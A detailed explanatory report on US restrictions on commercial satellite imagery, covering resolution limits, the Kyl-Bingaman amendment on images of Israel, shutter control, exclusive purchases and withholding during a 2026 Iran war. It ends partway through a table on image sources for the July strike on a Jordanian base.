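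The alternative is a wider mirror, which requires a heavier satellite and a bigger rocket. To separate details of 10 centimetres from WorldView-3's orbit, a satellite would need a mirror about 4.1 metres wide, compared with 2.4 metres for the Hubble Space Telescope. Planet's shoebox-sized satellites are only about 10 centimetres across. For a mirror of that width at an altitude of 475 kilometres, the formula gives a resolution of 3.2 metres, close to that of the pictures Planet sells from them. Trajectory put the cost of one of these satellites at under $1 million and that of WorldView-3 at $650 million. Few companies could raise that much, so for some years American officials could control the sharpest commercial images by regulating two or three companies.

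### From half a metre to a quarter

Zitz remembers a "10-meter rule" that stopped American companies from launching satellites that took sharper images. In the late 1980s, Soviet sellers offered 5-metre images. Vedda explains that President Clinton's 1994 directive set no numerical limit because its drafters expected the technology to keep improving. Officials instead wrote limits into individual licences.

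In December 2000 the government licensed Space Imaging to operate a half-metre satellite, the company announced in *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World's Only*. One early condition, according to Cole (2001) in *Space*, was that the company wait 24 hours before delivering a picture, so that an attacker couldn't use it to target American forces in near real time. The delay would have protected ships and mobile launchers better than runways.

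The government's hold on half-metre satellite images delayed nothing for nearly seven years, because no company sold such images until WorldView-1 launched in 2007. The government dropped the hold at some point between 2003 and 2017. Vedda does not link this to any particular competitor, although France's Pléiades satellites had begun supplying half-metre images by 2012.

The half-metre limit began to matter in 2008, when GeoEye-1 reached orbit. GeoEye-1 could take 0.41-metre images and WorldView-2 could take 0.46-metre ones, but the operators had to degrade them to 0.5 metres for other customers, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. Degrading a GeoEye-1 image removed about a third of its pixels. Images from WorldView-3, then under construction, would have lost more than 60 per cent.

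DigitalGlobe asked for a looser limit in May 2013. It cited foreign governments' plans for higher-resolution satellites, according to Spaceflight Now. It also complained that aerial photography firms could sell sharper pictures with few restrictions, the trade publication SpaceNews reported. The request went to the White House and took 13 months, although officials normally had 120 days. The intelligence agencies, DigitalGlobe's largest customers, backed the request in April 2014. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later told Trajectory that a more competitive supplier could take more risks on new technology.

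In June 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 0.25 metres for black-and-white images and 1 metre for colour. WorldView-3's sharpest images could not be sold until the satellite had been in service for six months. They went on sale on 25 February 2015, according to Apollo Mapping's *A Monthly Update on WorldView-3*.

The half-metre limit restricted sales for about six years and ended before any foreign satellite had surpassed it. South Korea offered 0.4-metre images in 2015, but only by resampling coarser ones in software, which adds pixels without adding much detail. Airbus reached 0.3 metres in 2021. Aircraft competed with satellites in open countries such as the United States, but they couldn't photograph closed ones such as North Korea for paying customers. By lifting the limit, the US government gave up perhaps seven years of control over the sharpest images of closed countries,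 largely to help an American company sell images of open ones. A Reuters report, reprinted in the Japanese research institute NICT's bulletin *北米連携センター定期報告*, put the new market at up to $400 million.

### Radar

Until 2009, American companies could not sell radar images finer than 3 metres. German and Italian satellites with a resolution of 1 metre had reached orbit in June 2007, and Israel's TecSAR followed in January 2008. On 24 August 2009, NOAA licensed the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman to operate a 1-metre radar satellite, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Approval for 1-Meter Commercial Radar Satellite*.

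Northrop planned to base its satellite on TecSAR and buy components from the Israeli manufacturer. But in October of that year, SpaceNews reported that the company would not build anything without a firm government commitment. The first American commercial radar images came more than a decade later. The 3-metre limit had stayed in place for about two years after it stopped being useful, and removing it was not enough to create an American competitor.

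Officials then loosened the limit in steps. In October 2015 they licensed a Virginia company, XpressSAR, to collect radar images finer than a metre, Apogeo Spatial reported. The sellers of Germany's TerraSAR-X images offered resolution as fine as 25 centimetres, and the German space agency confirmed that the country's law sets no fixed limit, according to EOmag. An early draft of the Commerce Department's revised rules included a permanent radar limit of 25 centimetres, but the department dropped it from the final version, Breaking Defense (2020) reported.

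The same figure, 25 centimetres, appeared in one of the temporary conditions that NOAA lifted in 2023. Until then, according to SpaceNews, Umbra could sell images no finer than that and could supply the sharper underlying data only to the US government. This limit expired, so its removal did not depend on a foreign company matching Umbra first.

### Shortwave infrared and the Alberta fires

Shortwave infrared light has wavelengths two to four times as long as green light. It passes through smoke and helps analysts identify minerals and tell some camouflage from living plants. WorldView-3 records it with pixels 3.7 metres wide, but DigitalGlobe at first had to sell the images at 7.5 metres. Each pixel sold therefore replaced four, and Walter Scott, DigitalGlobe's founder, complained that the company had to discard three-quarters of what it collected, according to Trajectory's *Regulation*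 (2016).

In SpaceNews, Scott gave the example of the 2016 wildfires in Alberta, when DigitalGlobe sent the provincial government infrared images that showed where the fires were burning beneath the smoke. The company had to degrade the images first, which Scott said made firefighters less confident in their decisions. He had a commercial interest in changing the rule, and 7.5-metre pixels can still show a fire front, so the harm is hard to gauge.

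The limit was in force from at least February 2015, when the data went on sale, to mid-2016. The company later released the data at 3.7 metres, according to *WorldView-3 SWIR Now Delivered at 3.7-meter Resolution*, an announcement by the reseller Apollo Mapping. At the end of 2021, the foreign shortwave infrared data that NOAA (2022) used as its benchmark still had 30-metre pixels. This was the hardest American limit to get round because nobody else sold the sharper data, so it affected fire services as well as hostile armies.

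### The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment

Congress imposed the limit on images of Israel. The analyst Matt Korda told NPR that the law doesn't protect American territory in the same way (Michigan Public, 2023).

Israeli officials had worried for years that neighbouring states would buy American satellite images. Zerbini and Fradley trace Israel's lobbying to 1992, when the United Arab Emirates tried to buy an imaging satellite from an American company. The State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure. In 1994 another American company, Eyeglass, planned a ground station in Riyadh that would have given Saudi Arabia detailed images of Israel. Members of Congress objected, and the company promised not to photograph Israel.

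President Clinton then declassified the Corona archive. On 25 June 1996, the Israeli newspaper Yediot Aharonot printed a Corona picture of the Dimona nuclear reactor on its front page. Senator Jon Kyl introduced the amendment the next day, and it became part of the defence authorisation act for 1997.

Under the amendment, the government may license images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those "available from commercial sources". Regulators took this to mean foreign sources, so the limit should change with the level of detail available on the foreign market. The same test applies to declassifying old spy photographs. When Zerbini and Fradley wrote, at least a hundred Gambit pictures of Israel from the 1960s were still secret for this reason.

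Officials first accepted a limit of 1 metre, reasoning that Russia's 2-metre film was as good as 1-metre digital images. In July 1998 they changed the limit to 2 metres. Ikonos was launched the next year, and its owner could sell 0.82-metre images of the rest of the world but only 2-metre images of Israel. Regulators also applied the limit to Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights, although the amendment doesn't mention them.

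Foreign companies took more than a decade to start selling images sharper than the limit. Airbus began selling half-metre Pléiades images of Israel and the Palestinian territories in 2012, and UN analysts used them to assess damage in Gaza in 2014. South Korea's Kompsat-3A then provided 0.4-metre images. NOAA had promised in 2006 to review the foreign market at least once a year, but Zerbini and Fradley found a record of only one review, in 2007.

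### Two archaeologists and the 2-metre limit

Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley were archaeologists at Oxford who used satellite images to monitor ancient sites across the Middle East. They could see the pits that looters dig in half-metre images but not in 2-metre images, which still showed new buildings and farmland. Fradley (2020) recalls in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* that he and Zerbini spent two weeks in March 2017 looking for a way round the limit on resolution.

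They found that they could buy foreign images, though some sellers didn't know this was allowed. One American reseller refused their request for Pléiades images, then agreed after making checks. Another insisted it couldn't sell them Pléiades images finer than 2 metres, but offered Kompsat-3A images, which were sharper. Neither had any legal reason to refuse, because the limit applies to satellite operators with American licences, not to resellers.

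NOAA began a review that August and rejected the archaeologists' conclusion in October 2018. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018), it accepted that foreign satellites were taking sharper images, but said that very few of those images were for sale, that customers had to apply for them, and that licences often stopped buyers from sharing them.

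Campaigners kept raising the matter at public meetings, and NOAA reviewed it again in 2020. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020) reports that the agency approached 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel with a resolution finer than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA obtained 12 sample images and had each one measured twice. The sharpest had a resolution of 0.4 metres, which became the new limit for both new and archived images in July 2020, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020).

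Pléiades and Kompsat-3A had been in orbit for years before the 2018 refusal, so a change in the market probably doesn't explain the different result in 2020. *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, by the archaeologists' project EAMENA, attributes the refusal to how NOAA had checked availability. The project understands that NOAA had made anonymous enquiries to American retailers, many of which wrongly believed that the limit applied to them. The legal test also left officials plenty of room to decide either way. In 2020, fewer than a third of the sellers NOAA approached would clearly supply the images, but the agency still called the images "readily and consistently available".

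The 2-metre limit on images of Israel lasted 22 years, and foreign companies openly sold sharper images for the last eight. The limit still had some effect in those years because sellers and customers believed in it. DigitalGlobe had won its change to the general limit in 13 months, with large sales at stake and the support of the intelligence agencies. Zerbini and Fradley argue that American companies had little to gain from challenging the limit on Israel and risked annoying the government that licensed them, so two researchers made the case instead.

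The new 0.4-metre limit was soon outdated too. Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites have taken 0.3-metre images of Israel and Gaza since 2021, but NOAA had not reconsidered the limit by about the start of 2024, according to EAMENA. Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported that American companies were still working under it when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The old limit has also left a gap in the free archives that researchers use. EAMENA counted 93 detailed images of the old city of Sana'a, in Yemen, on Google Earth since 2004, but 12 images of Gaza City, only four of them high-resolution.

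## Government orders to stop imaging, and exclusive purchases

Limits on resolution apply all the time. For emergencies, the US government can also use *shutter control*, which means ordering a licensed operator to stop photographing an area or to stop releasing the pictures. It has had this power since the 1990s and apparently has never used it. In 2001, it instead bought pictures of the Afghan war zone to keep them from other customers.

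### How an order reaches a satellite company

Licences issued in the 1990s let the Secretary of Commerce limit the collection or distribution of images when national security, international obligations or foreign policy "may be compromised", according to Issues in Science and Technology. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) still allowed the government to restrict certain images to itself and recipients it approved.

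Several departments agreed on the current procedure in an April 2017 memorandum, now an appendix to the licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. If the concern is national security, the Secretary of Defense decides, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If it is an international obligation or foreign policy, the Secretary of State decides. Neither can delegate the decision. Unless the matter is too urgent, the secretary responsible first tries to agree on the terms with the Commerce Department.

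The deciding secretary then sends Commerce a determination that describes the interest at risk, and Commerce must notify the companies immediately. A Commerce Secretary who thinks the order is wrong must issue it anyway and object at the same time. With the order already in force, the president's national security adviser tries to settle the dispute within seven working days and can refer it to the president.

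The memorandum says that an order should cover "the smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary". Officials should also consider milder measures, such as delaying the pictures, blurring them or narrowing the satellite's field of view. The 2020 licensing rules made this wording harder to change. NOAA explains in its commentary on that part of the Code of Federal Regulations that later versions of the memorandum will not apply to licensees unless the government goes through a public rule-making. But the memorandum sets no maximum area or number of days, so a secretary who judged it necessary could stop imaging of an entire region for the length of a war.

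The 2020 rules also exempted Tier 1 companies, whose images have a foreign equivalent on the market. But NOAA judges foreign availability for the market in general, not for a particular place and day. A foreign company may sell comparable images but have no satellite over a harbour on the morning a fleet sails. Even then, the government can't order a Tier 1 company to stop imaging the harbour.

Companies subject to orders must be ready for one at any time. They must name two contacts and be able to encrypt their satellite links with keys of at least 256 bits. NOAA can ask them to demonstrate this as though an order had just arrived. During a real order, officials can inspect any part of the system immediately, without the usual 48 hours' notice. The government can fine a company that disobeys, seize equipment under a warrant, or ask a federal court to suspend or end its licence.

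### No known order

In January 2002 the Congressional Research Service reported that the US government had not invoked shutter control. For later years the evidence comes mostly from journalists. Defense One's *US says it won’t tell space-imagery companies to stop showing Gaza photos* (2023) reported that the power had "never yet been used", and quoted a NOAA spokesman saying the agency was not considering additional restrictions. In May 2026 Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the government had still never formally invoked it. Planet was by then withholding pictures of Iran, but *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that the company was complying with a request.

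The memorandum doesn't require the government to announce an order, so a short one could conceivably be kept secret. A long one would be hard to hide because customers would notice the missing pictures.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. They presume it is unconstitutional unless the government can justify it. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

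American broadcasters applied this principle to satellite pictures in the 1990s. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Radio-Television News Directors Association objected that the licence clause let the government block pictures without proving a "clear and present danger" or imminent harm to the country. Some critics wanted a stricter test that required the government to prove an order would save lives. Defenders of the clause replied that national security was reason enough, even if officials couldn't specify the danger in advance.

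Foreign policy was harder to defend as a reason for stopping imaging. The Congressional Research Service reported a dispute over whether the 1992 licensing law allowed it, since the phrase appeared in President Clinton's 1994 directive. Critics thought the phrase was vague enough to cover almost anything, and one proposal would have replaced it with the protection of American diplomatic staff, buildings and operations. The 2020 rules kept foreign policy as a reason.

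The government's best answer to a First Amendment challenge is that an order binds the satellite operator, not newspapers. The operator accepted the condition when it took its licence, and a newspaper can still publish any picture it already has or buy others abroad. Columbia Journalism Review considers shutter control largely safe from such a challenge for this reason.

This answer works better for an order not to point a camera at a harbour, which regulates how a company operates a spacecraft, than for an order not to release a picture the company has already taken. The second order looks more like censorship, particularly if the company gives pictures to the press itself. Vantor, then called Maxar, told Defense One that its "news bureau" supplied images to news outlets "for the purpose of documenting history". The distinction would also be harder to maintain if a broadcaster owned the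 satellite.

Supporters of the power can point out that American companies have obeyed the limit on images of Israel since the 1990s. Kruczek (2026) argues in *When Washington Closes the Shutter* that this limit established the government's right to restrict publication as a condition of a licence. But companies can obey a rule for decades without a court deciding whether it is constitutional.

No court has ruled on shutter control because there has been no order to challenge. The Congressional Research Service expected a lawsuit if the government ever issued one. A satellite company would have reason not to sue, since the government is usually its largest customer. News organisations would have more to gain, but they would first have to persuade a court that an order addressed to someone else had violated their rights. The government may also prefer to leave the question open, because companies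 then have to take the possibility of an order seriously, and a defeat in court would remove that pressure.

### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, Space Imaging's Ikonos was the only commercial satellite selling pictures of the country at a resolution of about a metre. According to Kruczek, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), now the NGA, signed a contract that day for exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures of Afghanistan. The contract also covered pictures already taken since the attacks of 11 September.

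The initial price was just over $1.9 million. That was more than a third of what American intelligence agencies spent on commercial images each year in the late 1990s, but tiny for a war budget. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department asked for $1 billion for commercial satellite images from the emergency fund that Congress approved after the attacks.

NIMA could use the pictures itself and decided which ones, if any, the public could see. The contract ran for 30 days, and in November the agency extended it for another 30, which would have taken it to early December. Kruczek puts the blackout at about five months, but the Congressional Research Service's report, updated in January 2002, mentions no further extension.

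Buying exclusive rights to the images was easier than ordering the company to stop imaging. An order would have needed a decision by a cabinet secretary and would probably have ended in court. The purchase needed only a willing seller, and Space Imaging's head of government affairs called the deal "a wonderful business transaction". An order could also have done severe financial harm to a company in an industry that had yet to make a profit, and it would have shown customers everywhere that the US government could cut off an American supplier. The purchase cut them off too, but as a commercial deal it set no legal precedent.

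The purchase affected the press much as a government order would have. Reporters Without Borders called it "disguised censorship". Journalists had no obvious way to challenge it, because a company is generally free to sell to only one customer.

The purchase kept one-metre pictures from news organisations and aid groups during the first weeks of the war, but it is less clear that it protected American troops. The Congressional Research Service thought satellite pictures might add little to what terrorist groups could learn in other ways, and noted that most countries in tense regions lacked the means to make full use of them. But it also saw a danger that commercial pictures could expose American counter-terrorism operations. It is hard to tell whether that would have happened in Afghanistan without the contract.

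### Why one contract would no longer be enough

The Afghan purchase worked because only one company had the imagery. That was already changing in October 2001, when the sharper QuickBird satellite reached orbit. India had also recently launched a one-metre satellite. The Congressional Research Service predicted that shutter control and exclusive contracts would become less effective as more foreign satellites reached orbit.

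The market is now far larger. In 2025, NOAA estimated that about 80 American licensees would file annual certificates under federal licensing rules, though not all of them sell detailed images. Outside the United States, China's Chang Guang alone has launched more than 100 satellites.

A rough calculation shows what a buyout might cost. Suppose the Pentagon wanted every detailed picture of one country for a month, and had to pay the owners of 100 satellites the 2001 price for each satellite:

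100 × $1.9 million = $190 million a month

At that rate it would spend the NRO's average annual budget for commercial optical images, $200 million to $300 million, in less than two months. The true price could be lower, because many modern satellites are small and cheap, or much higher, because the sellers would know how badly the buyer needed the images. Kruczek calls the idea "financially absurd", but a government at war could probably afford it for a few weeks.

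Getting every seller to agree would be harder. If ten companies each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would accept would be about 35 per cent. With 20 companies it would be 12 per cent. Each acceptance also makes refusal more profitable, because the companies still in the market face less competition and can charge more. Some suppliers would not sell at any price. China Siwei belongs to the Chinese state, and the European Union gives its Sentinel images away. Todd Harrison, a defence analyst, told Defense One in 2023 that the number of companies and the variety of their products made it "complicated and logistically difficult" to buy everything.

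An exclusive purchase could still work for a product that only one company sells, such as Planet's daily coverage. Kruczek reported that Planet had record quarterly revenue of $81.3 million. That is about $27 million a month from all its customers, so the Pentagon could probably afford exclusive rights to Planet's daily pictures of one region. Other customers would lose the daily record of that region but could still buy sharper pictures of particular places from other companies.

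The same competition weakens government orders to stop imaging. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, acknowledged this in April 2026, saying that military leaders can try to tell companies what to do, but that the growing difficulty of hiding wartime operations is "just the way it is" (Breaking Defense, *Nowhere to hide*, 2026).

### Ukraine loses access in March 2025

Governments can also withhold pictures from a single user who depends on them for access. American companies had supplied Ukraine with much of its satellite imagery since before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* describes how Maxar and Planet photographed Russian troops massing at the border. Days before the invasion, BlackSky changed the planned orbits of two satellites to give Ukraine more pictures.

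The US government also bought commercial satellite images and shared them with Ukraine through an unclassified online platform. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the government suspended the country's access, Columbia Journalism Review reports. The suspension was temporary, and on 11 March, about a week after intelligence sharing stopped, the United States agreed to resume it following talks in Saudi Arabia.

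The government did not need shutter control for this. Companies could still photograph Ukraine and sell the pictures to others. Ukraine lost only the imagery the United States had paid for, but lost it immediately, in the middle of a war, and had no licence condition or court to appeal to. The government didn't have to show that the pictures endangered anyone, or limit the restriction to the smallest area and the shortest period.

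Ukraine had one important supplier outside American control, Finland's ICEYE. It had already bought continuous access to the company's radar images, but these could replace only part of what it had lost.

After the suspension, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from states that wanted "sovereign" satellites and data, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Poland ordered radar satellites two months later, and Germany signed a radar contract that December. Military purchases usually take longer than two months to prepare, so Poland had probably begun planning before the suspension. But a government with its own satellites no longer has to worry about losing access to American images, and the United States can't use that access to pressure it.

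## Voluntary withholding of imagery and the 2026 Iran war

Satellite companies can also withhold images voluntarily, because they fear someone will use the images to choose targets or because an important customer has asked them to. American companies did this during the war in Gaza. In 2026, Planet withheld most new images of the Middle East for about four months, first on its own initiative and then at the US government's request.

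### Gaza and Ukraine

Soon after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar (now Vantor) started limiting or delaying their pictures of the region. Planet held its pictures for 30 days but kept covering Gaza extensively, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). Researchers could still map the destruction of a neighbourhood a month late, but they couldn't use Planet's pictures to check a claim about the previous night's air strike. A report carried by Michigan Public in November 2023 pointed out that a company could end up helping one side by publishing recent pictures or by withholding them.

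Ukraine had no legal power over foreign satellite companies, so it negotiated with them. In May 2024 it announced a memorandum with several companies it didn't name to limit the distribution of pictures of its territory that Russia could exploit.

Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told Columbia Journalism Review that the 2026 restrictions were "business as usual", except that the public knew about them. They followed the earlier pattern, but they covered a much larger area and, from April, had no end date.

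### Planet's restrictions in 2026

In the first week of the war, news organisations could often publish satellite pictures before governments explained what had happened. On 2 March, CNN showed a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack.

On 6 March, Planet began holding new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. Customers normally received such pictures within a few hours. Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm hold back Gulf state images* (2026) reported that the hold did not apply to Iran, so for a few days customers could see damage from American and Israeli bombs sooner than damage from Iranian missiles.

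Planet told customers on 9 March it was extending the delay to 14 days, according to Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). The longer delay also covered all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Arana found that Planet's newest available pictures of the area from Egypt to the Gulf, and from Turkey to Djibouti, were from 6 March.

At this stage, Planet described the restrictions as its own decision. It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson told Payload that no government entity had requested the change (*Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*). The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* carried a similar denial.

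On 4 April, Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Planet expected to comply until the war ended. It would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest, a form of managed access.

Planet also backdated the new policy to 9 March. Under the earlier two-week delay, customers should already have had access to pictures taken up to 21 March, so backdating withdrew nearly two weeks of them.

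Planet's satellites kept taking images throughout. According to SatNews, the company downloaded them as usual but masked them in its online archive. Keeping the images meant it could release a record of the war later.

### Vantor's limits on customers

Vantor was already more restrictive than Planet before the war. Arana describes a long-standing policy of not distributing pictures of American or allied bases. In wartime, Vantor may also limit who can order new pictures or buy old ones if they show places where American, NATO or partner forces are operating, or places under enemy attack. A spokesperson told CBS News that Vantor was using these controls in parts of the Middle East by March.

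Early in the war, Vantor gave the press some sharp pictures, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. A Vantor executive wrote in a company blog post that widely available imagery makes it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days, the company had stopped releasing pictures of the Gulf to the press.

Shakil reported that Vantor told Reuters the government had not contacted it, but Planet's email said the request had gone to every provider. The email may have overstated how many companies the government had approached, and officials may have seen little need to ask a company that already refused to distribute pictures of American bases.

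A company can legally refuse such a request, but the US government is the largest customer of both companies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a New York Times opinion piece in which Ollie Ballinger, an open-source analyst, and the journalist Zach Toombs made this point. For the government, a request was also easier than shutter control, because it needed no formal determination and had no limits on area or duration.

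### A partial reopening

SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions and reopened its Middle East archive. Researchers began examining the withheld pictures, which showed damage to drone factories and new fortifications at underground military sites in Iran. The report didn't make clear whether Planet still delayed new pictures.

On 28 August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described access as limited. In October the American reseller Apollo Mapping announced in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that for six months it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of many places in the Middle East and some in Europe and North America. The affected areas had shrunk considerably in the previous few weeks.

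Access was still only partly restored in November, according to Ballinger and Toombs. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. By then, some fairly recent pictures were reaching the press. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) used an 18 September Planet picture of a Saudi airport. But on 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were still withholding pictures at Washington's request.

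### The European Union delays free images

On 26 May, the United States asked the European Union to delay the release of free Copernicus images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The request covered Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. The EU agreed on 13 July, 48 days later and six days after the United States resumed its attacks on Iran.

The delay covered a much smaller area than some reports suggested. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) said it covered the Gulf, and malagis' *EU imposes 24 hour delay on Copernicus Sentinel data*, a mapping blog post, included the Strait of Hormuz. But the coordinates in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) enclose about 105,000 square kilometres of open sea, roughly the area of Iceland, and the nearest corner is about 400 kilometres south-east of the strait. The zone contains no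 bases or cities, so the United States was probably trying to protect ships.

A one-day delay can make a ship much harder to find. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images appeared in less than three hours on average, according to malagis. A ship at 15 knots can travel about 80 kilometres in three hours and about 670 kilometres in 24. Someone using a day-old image would therefore have to search an area 64 times as large as with a three-hour-old one, and the ship might already have left the restricted zone.

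The decision has no stated end date. It also doesn't bind China, which has its own radar satellites comparable to Sentinel-1, as malagis points out.

### How much a delay protects different targets

A delay protects targets that move much better than ones that stay in place. Suppose that a picture is useful to an attacker only while its target is still in the same place. The half-life is the time in which half of all targets of that kind move. On average, the share of the picture's value that remains after a delay is:

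remaining value = 2^(−delay ÷ half-life)

If missile launchers have a half-life of one day, half of them have moved after one day and three-quarters after two. After 14 days, a picture of them keeps 2^(−14), or about 0.006 per cent, of its value. A picture of a building with a half-life of 1,000 days keeps 2^(−14 ÷ 1,000), or about 99 per cent, of its value after the same delay.

The half-lives in the table are assumptions for illustration. The delays are the EU's 1 day, Planet's 4 and 14 days, and 120 days, which is roughly the time from 9 March to Planet's reopening.

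| Target | Assumed half-life | Value left after 1 day | After 4 days | After 14 days | After 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship at sea | 6 hours | 6% | 0.002% | almost none | almost none |
| Mobile missile launcher | 1 day | 50% | 6% | 0.006% | almost none |
| Aircraft at a base | 7 days | 91% | 67% | 25% | 0.0007% |
| Building | 1,000 days | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 92% |

By this calculation, Planet's four-day hold would have done little to protect parked aircraft, while the 14-day hold would have made pictures of launchers nearly useless. Extending the hold to four months would mainly have protected things that stay in one place for weeks. It would have done little to hide buildings, and an attacker may not need a new picture of a building. Months into the war, free online maps still showed detailed and potentially sensitive information about American bases in the region, according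 to *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026).

The formula leaves out an important military use of imagery. Attackers use it to judge whether a missile hit its target and whether to fire again. A hangar may stay in the same place for decades, but images of damage to it are most useful before the next attack. Delaying the images can therefore make it harder to attack even a fixed target efficiently.

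A delay hampers journalists most in the first days after a strike. For other reporting, the date of the picture matters more than how quickly it arrives. In *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, Christoph Koettl recalls that in 2022 his team at The New York Times used satellite pictures to rebut Russia's claim that civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, had died after Russian soldiers left the town. Reporters could do the same with pictures that arrived two weeks late, but not if a company withheld them indefinitely.

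### How journalists coped

Planet's customers also include insurers, commodity traders and academic researchers, but journalists had few other ways of seeing the war. Iran's internet connectivity had fallen to about 1 per cent of normal, Payload reported, so little footage was getting out. Bellingcat's investigators were short of both photographs from the ground and satellite pictures to check them against, according to an account carried by Michigan Public.

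Reporters went to sellers outside the United States, including Soar in Australia, SI Imaging Services in South Korea and Up42 in Germany. Others used coarser public data. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show the extent of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. Chris Osieck and his colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran for New Lines Magazine. They modelled the smoke plumes from weather-satellite data and wind patterns, matched the plumes with videos posted online, and bought sharper pictures from Airbus when needed.

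The most ambitious project was the Washington Post's count of damage to American bases. The reporters combined Copernicus images and older Planet images with images published by Iran, which Iran said showed more than a hundred successful strikes. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Several of the targets were radar systems that warn of incoming attacks.

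The Post's count shows that the restrictions did not stop determined reporters from challenging the official account. But the reporters depended on what Iran chose to publish. They could easily have missed damage done after early March if Iran published no picture of it and it was too small to show up in Copernicus images.

Several reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that they had dropped stories about weapons, troop positions and damage to American equipment. Humanitarian groups also had more trouble assessing what civilians needed, according to Militarnyi.

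Amir Farhand, who founded the mapping platform Soar, reported "a massive spike" in fake pictures during the war, according to the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. The restrictions left investigators with fewer genuine pictures to compare them with, but AI image generators may have been the main cause of the increase.

### Where Iran could get pictures

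In May, Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American satellite company, though they could have obtained some indirectly. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* reports that China's MizarVision used images sold by Western satellite companies, but accounts of MizarVision's sources conflict. If some of its images came from American satellites, American companies could have made its work harder by withholding new ones.

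Iran also had its own satellites. The Financial Times found that it had acquired one in 2024 from a Chinese company that built and launched it. Iran's published pictures of damaged bases were good enough for the Post to identify individual structures. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, concluded that Iran had "actually quite good targeting of their own".

Russia may have supplied more imagery. According to a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Reuters reported in April, Russia made at least 24 satellite surveys covering 11 countries and shared the images with Iran (Ynetnews' *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026)). President Zelenskyy made a similar accusation in July (CBS News' *Zelenskyy accuses Russia of assisting Iran with satellite imagery of U.S. bases*). Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it has an interest in making these claims but also good reason to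 watch Russian satellites closely. In September, the Saudi analyst Nawaf Obaid also told CNN that Iran was using Russian capabilities (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*).

American officials made more specific accusations against Chinese companies. On 8 May, the State Department imposed sanctions on three of them. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026):

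- MizarVision had published open-source pictures detailing American military activity.
- The Earth Eye had provided satellite pictures to Iran.
- Chang Guang had photographed American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.

The accusation against MizarVision concerned publication. The department did not say that the company had supplied pictures directly to Iran.

The sanctions probably had little effect. China in Space expected them to have none in practice. The United States had already sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023, and if the State Department's accusations are correct, the company still took pictures for Iran in 2026.

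### The strike in Jordan

On 17 July, Iranian ballistic missiles hit a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in north-eastern Jordan, killing three American soldiers as they slept and wounding four others. These were the first American combat deaths since a ceasefire in April.

In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained detailed pictures of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack, citing American officials familiar with the matter. The officials considered the pictures the strongest evidence so far that Chinese support for Iran had led to American deaths, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026).

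Planet's full restrictions may no longer have applied on the day of the strike. The table shows what is known about each image source.

| Source | Restriction on 17 July | Did it cover the base? |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | SatNews had reported the reopening on 5 July, but some delay may have remained | Unclear, though the March restrictions had covered Jordan |
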